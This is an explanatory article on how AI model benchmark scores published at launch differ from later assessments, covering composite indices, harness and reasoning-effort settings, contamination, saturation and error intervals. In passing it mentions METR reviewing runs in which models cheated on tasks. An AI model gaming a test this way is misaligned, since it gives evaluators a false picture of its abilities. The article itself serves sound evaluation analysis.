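# Why launch-week scores of new AI models differ from later judgements

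## What is measured at a launch, and what is measured later

When a company releases a new AI model, it publishes test results the same day. Independent firms combine results like these into a single number, often within the same week. People use these numbers to judge which developer is ahead and to choose a model for their own work, as Lawrence Chan observed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024). More evidence follows over the next weeks and months. Users compare the model's answers with a rival's without knowing which model wrote which. Evaluators test it on private tasks, programmers report how well it works on their own projects, and a government institute publishes assessments of some models. These later judgements can place the model lower or higher than the launch numbers did.

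A *launch score* is a test result published within about a week of a model's release. A *later assessment* is a named measurement of the same model at a stated later date. Most of the other terms needed to compare the two describe test conditions.

### Tests and test conditions

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run on many models. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. A *composite index* combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The research organisation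 Epoch AI instead calculates its Capabilities Index by fitting one statistical model to all the scores it holds and inferring how hard each benchmark is. An AI model gets a rating only once Epoch has at least four results for it.

Testers almost always run a model inside software called a *harness*, which supplies its tools, memory and prompts and sets limits on its work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that its own scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences between harnesses. *Reasoning effort*, the setting that controls how much a model computes before it answers, can matter just as much. Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 points at the highest setting and 43 at the lowest.

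*Contamination* is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated score may reflect memory more than skill. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, addresses this worry about ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On a new set that OpenAI assembled from flaws of the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. Contamination may account for some of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, whereas the original benchmark also gives credit for lesser steps.

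A *held-out test* guards against contamination by keeping its tasks or answers private, so developers cannot train on them. CAISI built one called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and is scored on hidden test cases.

Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum, a problem called *saturation*. The six models in OpenAI's launch table all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, so it is hard to tell them apart. According to Epoch AI, the curve that links ability to score flattens near 0% and 100%, so models of quite different ability get similar scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September for this reason.

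An *arena* is a site where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical procedure turns the votes into ratings. The company Arena runs several, with separate leaderboards for text, coding, images and other uses. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Outsiders can run such a model on their own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, without relying on the developer's service.

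### The order in which evidence arrives

The developer's own table of scores comes first. OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra has about forty rows, far more than most outsiders will produce in the first days, and according to a note under it, the scores are "the maximum at any effort". Several rows are internal benchmarks that nobody else can repeat, and many cells for rival models are empty. OpenAI ran ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models find their way in unfamiliar environments, on its own harness with two settings changed, which it disclosed in a footnote. The table also shows Astra behind a rival on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where it scored 57.2% with tools against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A table like this is good evidence of what a model can do under conditions its developer chose. Chan advised reading the specific claims, which are "almost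 always correct", and distrusting the headline above them.

An independent index score can follow within a day of a launch. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and by 17 July the model ranked third on the Intelligence Index with 57 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The index makes models easier to compare because Artificial Analysis tests them all with the same prompting strategy and grading criteria, and reports results that a developer might omit. However, the index mainly tests English text, and the company measures speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately.

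Arena ratings depend on votes, so their timing varies more. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model goes on a leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September, entered the web-development leaderboard on 5 September, the agent leaderboard on 8 September and the text leaderboard on 11 September. GPT-5.6 Sol, out by 10 July, reached the agent leaderboard on 13 July but the text leaderboard only on 31 July. GLM-5.2 entered the text leaderboard on 16 June, the day it was released. A model can appear that quickly because Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under anonymous labels. Arena then marks the score as preliminary until enough votes come in after the release. The votes record which answers people prefer on questions they bring themselves. The agent leaderboard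 also uses data on behaviour, such as whether users download the files a model makes.

Private tests by specialist evaluators take longer still. METR, a nonprofit, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert needs for it) at which the model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind one estimate. Staff choose a harness using a small set of practice tasks, launch six runs on each task of a larger set (about 1,000 runs in all), and then look for runs in which the model cheated, with human reviewers checking the suspicious ones. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and the actual delay has varied widely. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month of its release, but it added GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, only on 4 February. It skips some models altogether, and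 after its May 2026 update it still had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A missing estimate therefore reflects METR's capacity rather than anything about the model. Readers who wait get a result based on private tasks and human review, on a scale that has a meaning outside the test.

Practitioners' reports have no fixed schedule. The earliest are quotations in the launch announcement from customers the developer picked, and these belong with the developer's own evidence. Independent reports appear from the first day and become more useful as people finish real projects with the model. They cover things that benchmarks mostly leave out, such as code style or how much supervision a model needs. Some, however, are responses to benchmark scores rather than separate evidence. In August 2026, for example, the software developer Simon Willison called Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing"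 in a note about its score on the Intelligence Index. Chan recommends keeping a private set of problems that current models cannot solve and trying each new release on them, which makes the resulting impression more like a test.

Government evaluations usually come last. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, and NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, published it on 17 July. (NIST's website now calls CAISI the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.) Politics can lengthen the delay. A former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalled in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months. Government testers can also be quick if they address a narrower question. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment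 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, appeared seven days after the model's release. It covered only hacking skills, and its estimate of overall cyber ability relied on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for the other models. Governments can offer held-out tests and access that few others get. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran American models with some of their safeguards switched off to see their full capability.

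### The gap and its sign

The *gap* is the launch score minus the later assessment, on a common scale. A positive gap means that the launch overstated the model. Chan gives a simple example. OpenAI announced in 2024 that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, when prompted to reason step by step. GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the method that OpenAI's table used for rival models, so the gap is +1.5 points.

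Most comparisons are harder, because an index score, an arena rating and a time horizon in hours have no common unit. One way round this is to ask which known model the new one resembles. Z.ai claimed at launch that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI measured it well below the older Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in an earlier CAISI evaluation. The gap is positive, meaning that the launch claim was higher than CAISI's result, but it can't be expressed in points. It casts doubt on Z.ai's comparison with Claude but does not show that the company's figures were false. CAISI reproduced two of its published results, on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, and agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding.

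Launch scores can also understate how good a model is. In 2024 Chan found Claude 3 Opus slightly better in use than any GPT-4 model then available, even though GPT-4 Turbo beat it on more than half of the benchmarks that both had scores for. GPT-6 Astra may be a more recent example. It led its predecessor by 0.3 points on the version of the Intelligence Index in OpenAI's launch table, and by 6 points on the version in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), published six days later.

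Later assessments can also be wrong, so a gap between a launch score and a later one isn't necessarily the launch score's error. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its time horizons in March 2026, and it warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are too short for the strongest models. In July 2026 Arena recalculated the ratings of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of 8 July and 24% in the joint British and American assessment of 23 July.

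Launch scores and later judgements sometimes differ because they measure different things, and neither is wrong. Chan notes that when OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions, their benchmark results got worse while people liked their answers more. Someone who wants a model for conversation should draw a different conclusion from that than someone who wants one for exam questions. The phrase *later consensus* is best kept for cases where several later assessments of different kinds agree on a ranking.

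### Four sources of a gap

Launch-week scores can differ from later ones partly because testers run different versions of a model or set it up differently. In April 2025, arena users voted on a variant of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta had released for download. The arena's operators acknowledged, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that the variant had been customised to please voters. Smaller differences also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

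Launch scores also depend on which test results developers choose to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that figures from developers' reports may be cherry-picked, so it adds its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model does well. The choice of tests can change a model's estimated lag by months. According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leading American models on DeepSeek's selection of tests and about eight months behind on the government's.

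Random error creates systematic gaps when somebody selects among the results. A second run, or a different draw of tasks, would give a somewhat different score, and this noise alone raises scores as often as it lowers them. But whoever reports the best of several attempts is selecting partly for luck. The top result on a noisy measure has probably been inflated by the noise, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*. Opportunities for this are common. For example, OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level, and Arena lets developers test several variants of a model before they release one.

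The measure can also change between a model's launch and later judgements of it. Testers replace saturated benchmarks, correct faulty answer keys and switch to new grading software, so the score of an unchanged model can move. After a grader change that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in August, most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. For comparison, the first and third models on that index had been three points apart three weeks earlier.

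## How a composite index is calculated and what its error bars leave out

Artificial Analysis averages benchmark results with fixed weights, whereas Epoch AI fits its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to whatever results are available, often from different tests for different models. The method affects which model ranks first, whether an old model's score can change, and how large a margin of error the publisher reports.

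### The weighted average

For the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis puts each result on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the products and reports the sum out of 100:

index = 100 × (weight 1 × result 1 + weight 2 × result 2 + … )

The weights add up to 1, and version 5.0.1 divides them among the nine benchmarks as shown below. The last column, calculated from the published weights and task counts, gives the index points a model gains by solving one more task in every run.

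| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight | Tasks | Runs | Points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produces files for long business projects | 15% | 91 | 1 | – |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Automates work across simulated business apps | 5% | 657 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions on long professional documents | 5% | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
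| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in open-source projects | 15% | 132 | 3 | 0.11 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks at a command line | 10% | 66 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Completes scientific tasks at a command line | 15% | 70 | 3 | 0.21 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | 40 | 5 | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answers factual questions | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | 0.003 |
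| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard academic questions | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and a low rate of made-up answers has a weight of 5%. The last column shows only accuracy.

Some tasks affect the index far more than others. Solving four more physics problems on CritPt raises it by one point, the same as answering 300 more questions correctly on AA-Omniscience. FrontierCode, the two Terminal-Bench tests and CritPt make up half of the index but have only 308 tasks between them.

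The scoring rules also shape the result. On GDP.pdf, a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion. On FrontierCode, it scores zero if it fails any check the test's makers treat as essential. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for unfinished work, but none if the model broke something it should have left alone. A cautious model can therefore beat one that gets more of the work done. That may suit a company that lets the model work unsupervised on its customer records, but not someone who checks every answer anyway.

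*AA Intelligence Index*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, lists four category scores for Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Their average is 26.05, close to the official total of 26.0. The total does not show that the model scored about three times as high in one category as in another.

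AA-Briefcase needs an additional step because most of its grading is comparative. AI judges look at the files that two models produced for the same task and choose the better one. Artificial Analysis combines these choices with the models' results on a pass-or-fail checklist to produce an *Elo rating*, a type of score first used in chess. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often one competitor will beat the other. An Elo rating has no natural maximum, so Artificial Analysis converts it with a fixed formula:

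result = (Elo − 500) / 2000, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1

The company set the scale so that GPT-5.5 at medium effort has an Elo rating of 1000. A rating of 1000 gives a result of 0.25, which contributes 3.75 points to the index. Each further 100 Elo points add 0.75 index points.

Elo ratings usually change as new competitors arrive and comparisons accumulate. To keep the index stable, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses when it adds a model. The AA-Briefcase rating on its website can keep changing, so, as Raschka points out, the four category scores may later fail to average to the official total. If a model's first rating was a little too high or too low, the error stays in its index score. The same version of the index may therefore show the same score three months after a launch, but this doesn't confirm the original AA-Briefcase rating.

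### Two models that swap places

Small changes in weights can change a ranking even when every test result stays the same. Take two invented models, A and B, with these category scores:

| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Index, equal weights | Index, more weight on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 50.0 | 48.5 |
| Model B | 45 | 50 | 55 | 46 | 49.0 | 49.5 |

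With four equal weights, A leads by one point. In the last column, five percentage points of weight move from knowledge work to science, which makes the weights 20%, 25%, 30% and 25% and puts B ahead by one point.

A's overall lead is the weighted sum of its leads in the four categories (+15, +10, −25 and +4). Moving one percentage point of weight from knowledge work to science reduces that lead by 0.4 points (the distance from +15 to −25, divided by 100). The two models tie after a move of only 2.5 percentage points, and it would be hard to justify giving science exactly 25% of the index rather than 27.5%.

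A swap like this is possible only if each model leads in at least one category, because no set of positive weights could put A behind if it led in all four. The category scores are therefore worth checking whenever two models are close. Dropping a test, as Artificial Analysis did with GPQA Diamond, also changes the weights by setting one to zero. Readers can choose weights to suit their own use too. For example, a programmer who will never ask a model about physics can reasonably set the science weight to zero and compare the coding scores.

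### The fitted scale

A weighted average works only if every model has a score on every benchmark. That becomes impractical over several years because benchmarks saturate. *Item response theory*, a branch of statistics, deals with the similar problem of comparing students who sat different exams.

Its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, on the same scale:

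chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The result is an S-shaped curve that shows how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. Every question has the same curve, shifted left or right according to its difficulty, so students who answered the same questions rank by how many they got right.

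The ECI differs in two ways. It treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question, with the model's score in place of the chance of a correct answer, and it gives each benchmark its own slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope determines how quickly scores on a benchmark rise as models improve. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, the slope reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a small improvement can take models from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. If easy and hard tasks are mixed, scores climb slowly.

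Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model with an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model with an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
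| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Turning the formula round gives the capability that a single score implies:

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

If luck adds five percentage points to a model's score when its true level is around 50%, the implied capability rises by about 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 1 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark, where scores rise quickly with capability, is therefore more informative than a shallow one with the same amount of noise, and it has more influence on the fit. This advantage disappears near the top of the scale. One percentage point on ARC-AGI corresponds to 0.2 ECI points when scores are near 50%, but to a full ECI point when they are near 95%.

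Epoch's program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the difficulty of those benchmarks. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a new model that scores well on it gets a high capability even if it was never tested on the first. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs scores between 10% and 90% on at least four of them.

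The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. All other scores can change, because a new result changes the estimated difficulty of a benchmark and with it the estimated capability of every model that took the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out within a month of each other in late 2025, later changed places in the index although neither model had changed. A table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which includes models up to December 2025, has Gemini at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026, Epoch AI had Gemini at 153.1 and GPT-5.2 at 153.3. Some of the change may come from additional results for the two models themselves, and some from the refitting.

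An ECI score from launch week is a provisional estimate, so a reader who wants to compare it with a later score should record its date. Comparing a new model's score with an old model's score from an earlier table mixes results from two different fits of the index.

### What one number loses

A single number is a good summary only if models that do well on one test also do well on others, which they mostly do. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The ECI's median correlation with the individual benchmarks was higher, at 0.90, partly because the ECI is calculated from those benchmarks. The lowest was 0.46.

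These correlations probably make the tests look more interchangeable than they are for someone comparing two new releases. Some of the benchmarks include models released years apart, and one has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI acknowledges that models so far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlation. This doesn't help someone choose between two models released in the same week, on which the tests are more likely to disagree. Epoch also warns that many of the correlations are based on only a few models.

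Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies *principal component analysis* to the same question. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second, independent sum that explains as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first component covered about half of the variation. All of the main benchmarks had positive weights in it, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, so a model that scores high on this component tends to be better at nearly everything.

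The second component was only just larger than what random data would produce. Models high on it did well at *agentic* tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own, and badly at vision and mathematics. These benchmarks had the largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
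| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The five models that scored highest on the component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, with GPT-5 last. A colleague of the post's author looked at the pattern and said "it's Claude", which led to the name *Claudiness*.

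The evidence for Claudiness is modest. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from similar models. It did the analysis around the release of Gemini 3 in November 2025, before any 2026 models existed. Still, the pattern fits what Anthropic was known to be working on, and it suggests why a user's judgement might differ from an index. Someone who wants a model to operate a computer and someone who wants it to prove theorems would rank Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 differently, and both could be right.

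The reason the first component is so large is less clear. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. One underlying ability may improve performance on almost any task, or many separate abilities may rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for training in each area. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a reader of launch scores. A high index score is good evidence about untested tasks if there is one ability, but if there are many, it is good evidence mainly about tasks like those in the index and a less reliable guide for users with unusual needs. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for many separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

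A model's rank on one benchmark can differ considerably from its overall rank. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has an ECI of 146.2 and solved 10% of the problems in the easier tiers of FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an ECI of 142.0 and solved 19%. A mathematician who chose between them by ECI would have picked the one that solved fewer of these problems. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are a better starting point for someone with a specialised use. It warns that highly specialised models may get a low general ECI despite being very good in their own field.

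*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the index's single capability with four: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. The post also puts groups of people on the same scale. Most do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can be right for both tests. The four-part version was much better than the one-part version at predicting scores that the researchers had held back. Part of that improvement may come from the human results, which fit a single scale badly, rather than from differences between AI models.

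Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, too few to determine the four abilities on their own. Repeated runs of the program gave different answers until the researchers added assumptions, including that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. That assumption is reasonable in general, but it is awkward for judging a launch, when people often want to know whether the new model is better than the old one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, admits that one number can't really capture a model's capabilities, but defends using one as the simplest approach, with results that agree with expert judgement.

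The distances between scores are also less reliable than the ranking. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay of August 2026, objects that the spacing comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The objection seems right, because Epoch assumes that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-curve. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another while largely preserving the ranking, so a claim that one lead is twice as big as another depends on the choice of curve.

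### What a stated interval covers

Artificial Analysis has put the margin of error of its index at less than ±1%, based on repeated runs of the same tests. The margin describes how much the index varies because language models choose their words partly at random. For a model with 57 points, that is at most about one point either way.

The interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks on each of the four small tests that make up half of the index, and solves the same ones every time. Repeated runs would show no variation on those tests, but the score could easily have been two or three points higher or lower if the tests had contained a different 308 tasks of the same kind. The standard formula for sampling error gives a 95% margin of about ±2.9 index points from those four tests alone. This is close to the worst case, because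 real models solve some tasks only some of the time. Two models that take the same tasks also share some of this error, so the difference between their scores is more certain than the two separate margins suggest. Even so, a margin of ±1% is too narrow for judging whether a model would also do better on work that isn't in the index, which is what most readers want to know.

The ECI's intervals are wider because they include disagreement between benchmarks. In its current method, Epoch AI estimates how far scores on each benchmark scatter around the expected curve, then uses that to calculate a range of plausible capabilities for each model. It publishes the middle 90% of that range. The September 2026 figures came from an older procedure, a *bootstrap*, which refits the index many times on random resamples of the data to measure how much the scores change. With either method, a model that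 does very well on some tests and poorly on others gets a wider interval than one whose results all indicate the same level of capability.

These were the four highest scores in the data that Epoch AI used in September, with two older models for comparison:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
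| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

The four leaders are within 1.4 points of each other, and each interval is about six points wide, so Epoch's data do not show which is best. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, so a three-point error equals two or three months of progress.

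The width of a model's interval depends on its position on the scale as well as its age. GPT-5.1 has a narrow interval partly because it is so close to GPT-5, one of the two fixed points, which have no uncertainty by definition. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two. The leaders are more than ten points above GPT-5, where few benchmarks are hard enough to separate them. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 came out in August 2026 but is lower on the scale, at 155.2, and its interval is less than four points wide. More results usually narrow an interval. The interval for GPT-5.2 shrank from 8.0 points to 3.4 between the table with models up to December 2025 and the one from September 2026.

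Intervals can also be lopsided, which the headline score does not show. In the September data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has an ECI of 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The upper end is above Gemini 3 Pro's score. An interval like that probably means that the model has few results or that its results conflict, so it is worth looking up the individual scores.

Neither kind of interval allows for errors that push all of a model's scores in the same direction. If a developer trained its model to do well on popular benchmarks, the ECI will be too high, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and consistent results on those benchmarks will make the interval narrower. According to *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch also uses a model's best score on each benchmark. This favours models that testers have tried at many settings and introduces a slight winner's curse. Running the same tests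 more often would not reduce either problem.

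## Checking which model, settings and software produced the score

Repeated runs show how much a score varies with the same setup, but changing the setup can shift the score much more. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a practitioner's guide to launch announcements, treats a score as a function of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. Its author would bet that slight changes to these inputs could reorder the top five models on most benchmarks.

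Differences in setup probably matter little for simple tests. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores for leading models with its own runs and found no statistically significant differences. This multiple-choice test needs little more than a question, four answers and a prompt. Setup matters much more when a model works through a task in many steps, and such benchmarks make up 60% of the current Intelligence Index.

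### The checkpoint

A company may test one *checkpoint*, or saved version of a model, and release another after further training. It may also compress the model after testing to make it cheaper to run. An arena's voters may get a different version again, as they did with Llama 4 Maverick. One name can also cover several models. OpenAI released more than one version of GPT-4o, and Epoch AI treats versions with different release dates as separate models.

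Readers can compare the tested model's full identifier, which often includes a date, with that of the model they can use. If the model is open-weight, outsiders can also run it themselves. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor a configuration error had reduced the model's performance. With a closed model, outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer to say which version it tested.

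### Reasoning effort

GPT-5 scored 67 points at medium reasoning effort, 64 at low and 44 at minimal on the version of the Intelligence Index in use in August 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). It used 82 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to complete the tests at high effort and 3.5 million at minimal. A score from the highest setting is therefore a poor guide for someone who plans to use a cheap, fast one.

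The effort setting often appears after the model's name, as "high", "xhigh" or "max". If a developer reports the best result from any effort setting, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, different rows of the table may come from different settings, and the model may not achieve all of those scores at any single one.

Testers can also run a model at the wrong effort level without noticing. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels when Epoch used it on Amazon's servers through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The effort setting had not reached Amazon correctly. Identical results at different effort levels are a warning sign that readers can spot without seeing any code.

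### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest recent case of a harness changing a score. Models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. The foundation behind the benchmark ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses at every effort level. These are the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, on a set of games that is not fully public, with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

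| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapter uses two features of OpenAI's service, one that preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and one that condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off the oldest part.

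OpenAI explained why this matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both settings enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

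For Astra, the choice of harness mattered more than the effort setting. With the adapter and no reasoning, it scored 34 points higher than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort. Effort made a large difference in the standard harness, though Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference. The runs at maximum effort cost the least in both harnesses.

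OpenAI put the 99.9% in the opening paragraph of its launch announcement without naming the harness there. Many reports then compared it with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a score from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. The comparison mixes two tests:

- 99.9% − 7.8% = 92.1 points (Astra with the adapter, Sol in the standard harness)
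- 62.7% − 7.8% = 54.9 points (both in the standard harness)

The like-for-like pair is 62.7% and 7.8%, an eightfold rise. The other 37.2 points come from changing Astra's harness.

Comparing both models with the adapter would also be fair, but Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, unlike Astra's 99.9%. If the adapter had also tripled Sol's 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23%, and Astra's lead would have been about 77 points. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests the standard harness may understate the gap between the two models for people who use OpenAI's features.

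Which score to use depends on the purpose. OpenAI recommends tests with both features on because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex work that way, which is a good argument for anyone who will use the model in those products. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that it can compare companies on equal terms, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage without special help. Rival models can also gain from a better harness. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% at first, then completed every level in a harness that Nvidia built. Astra's near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it is better than Opus 5.

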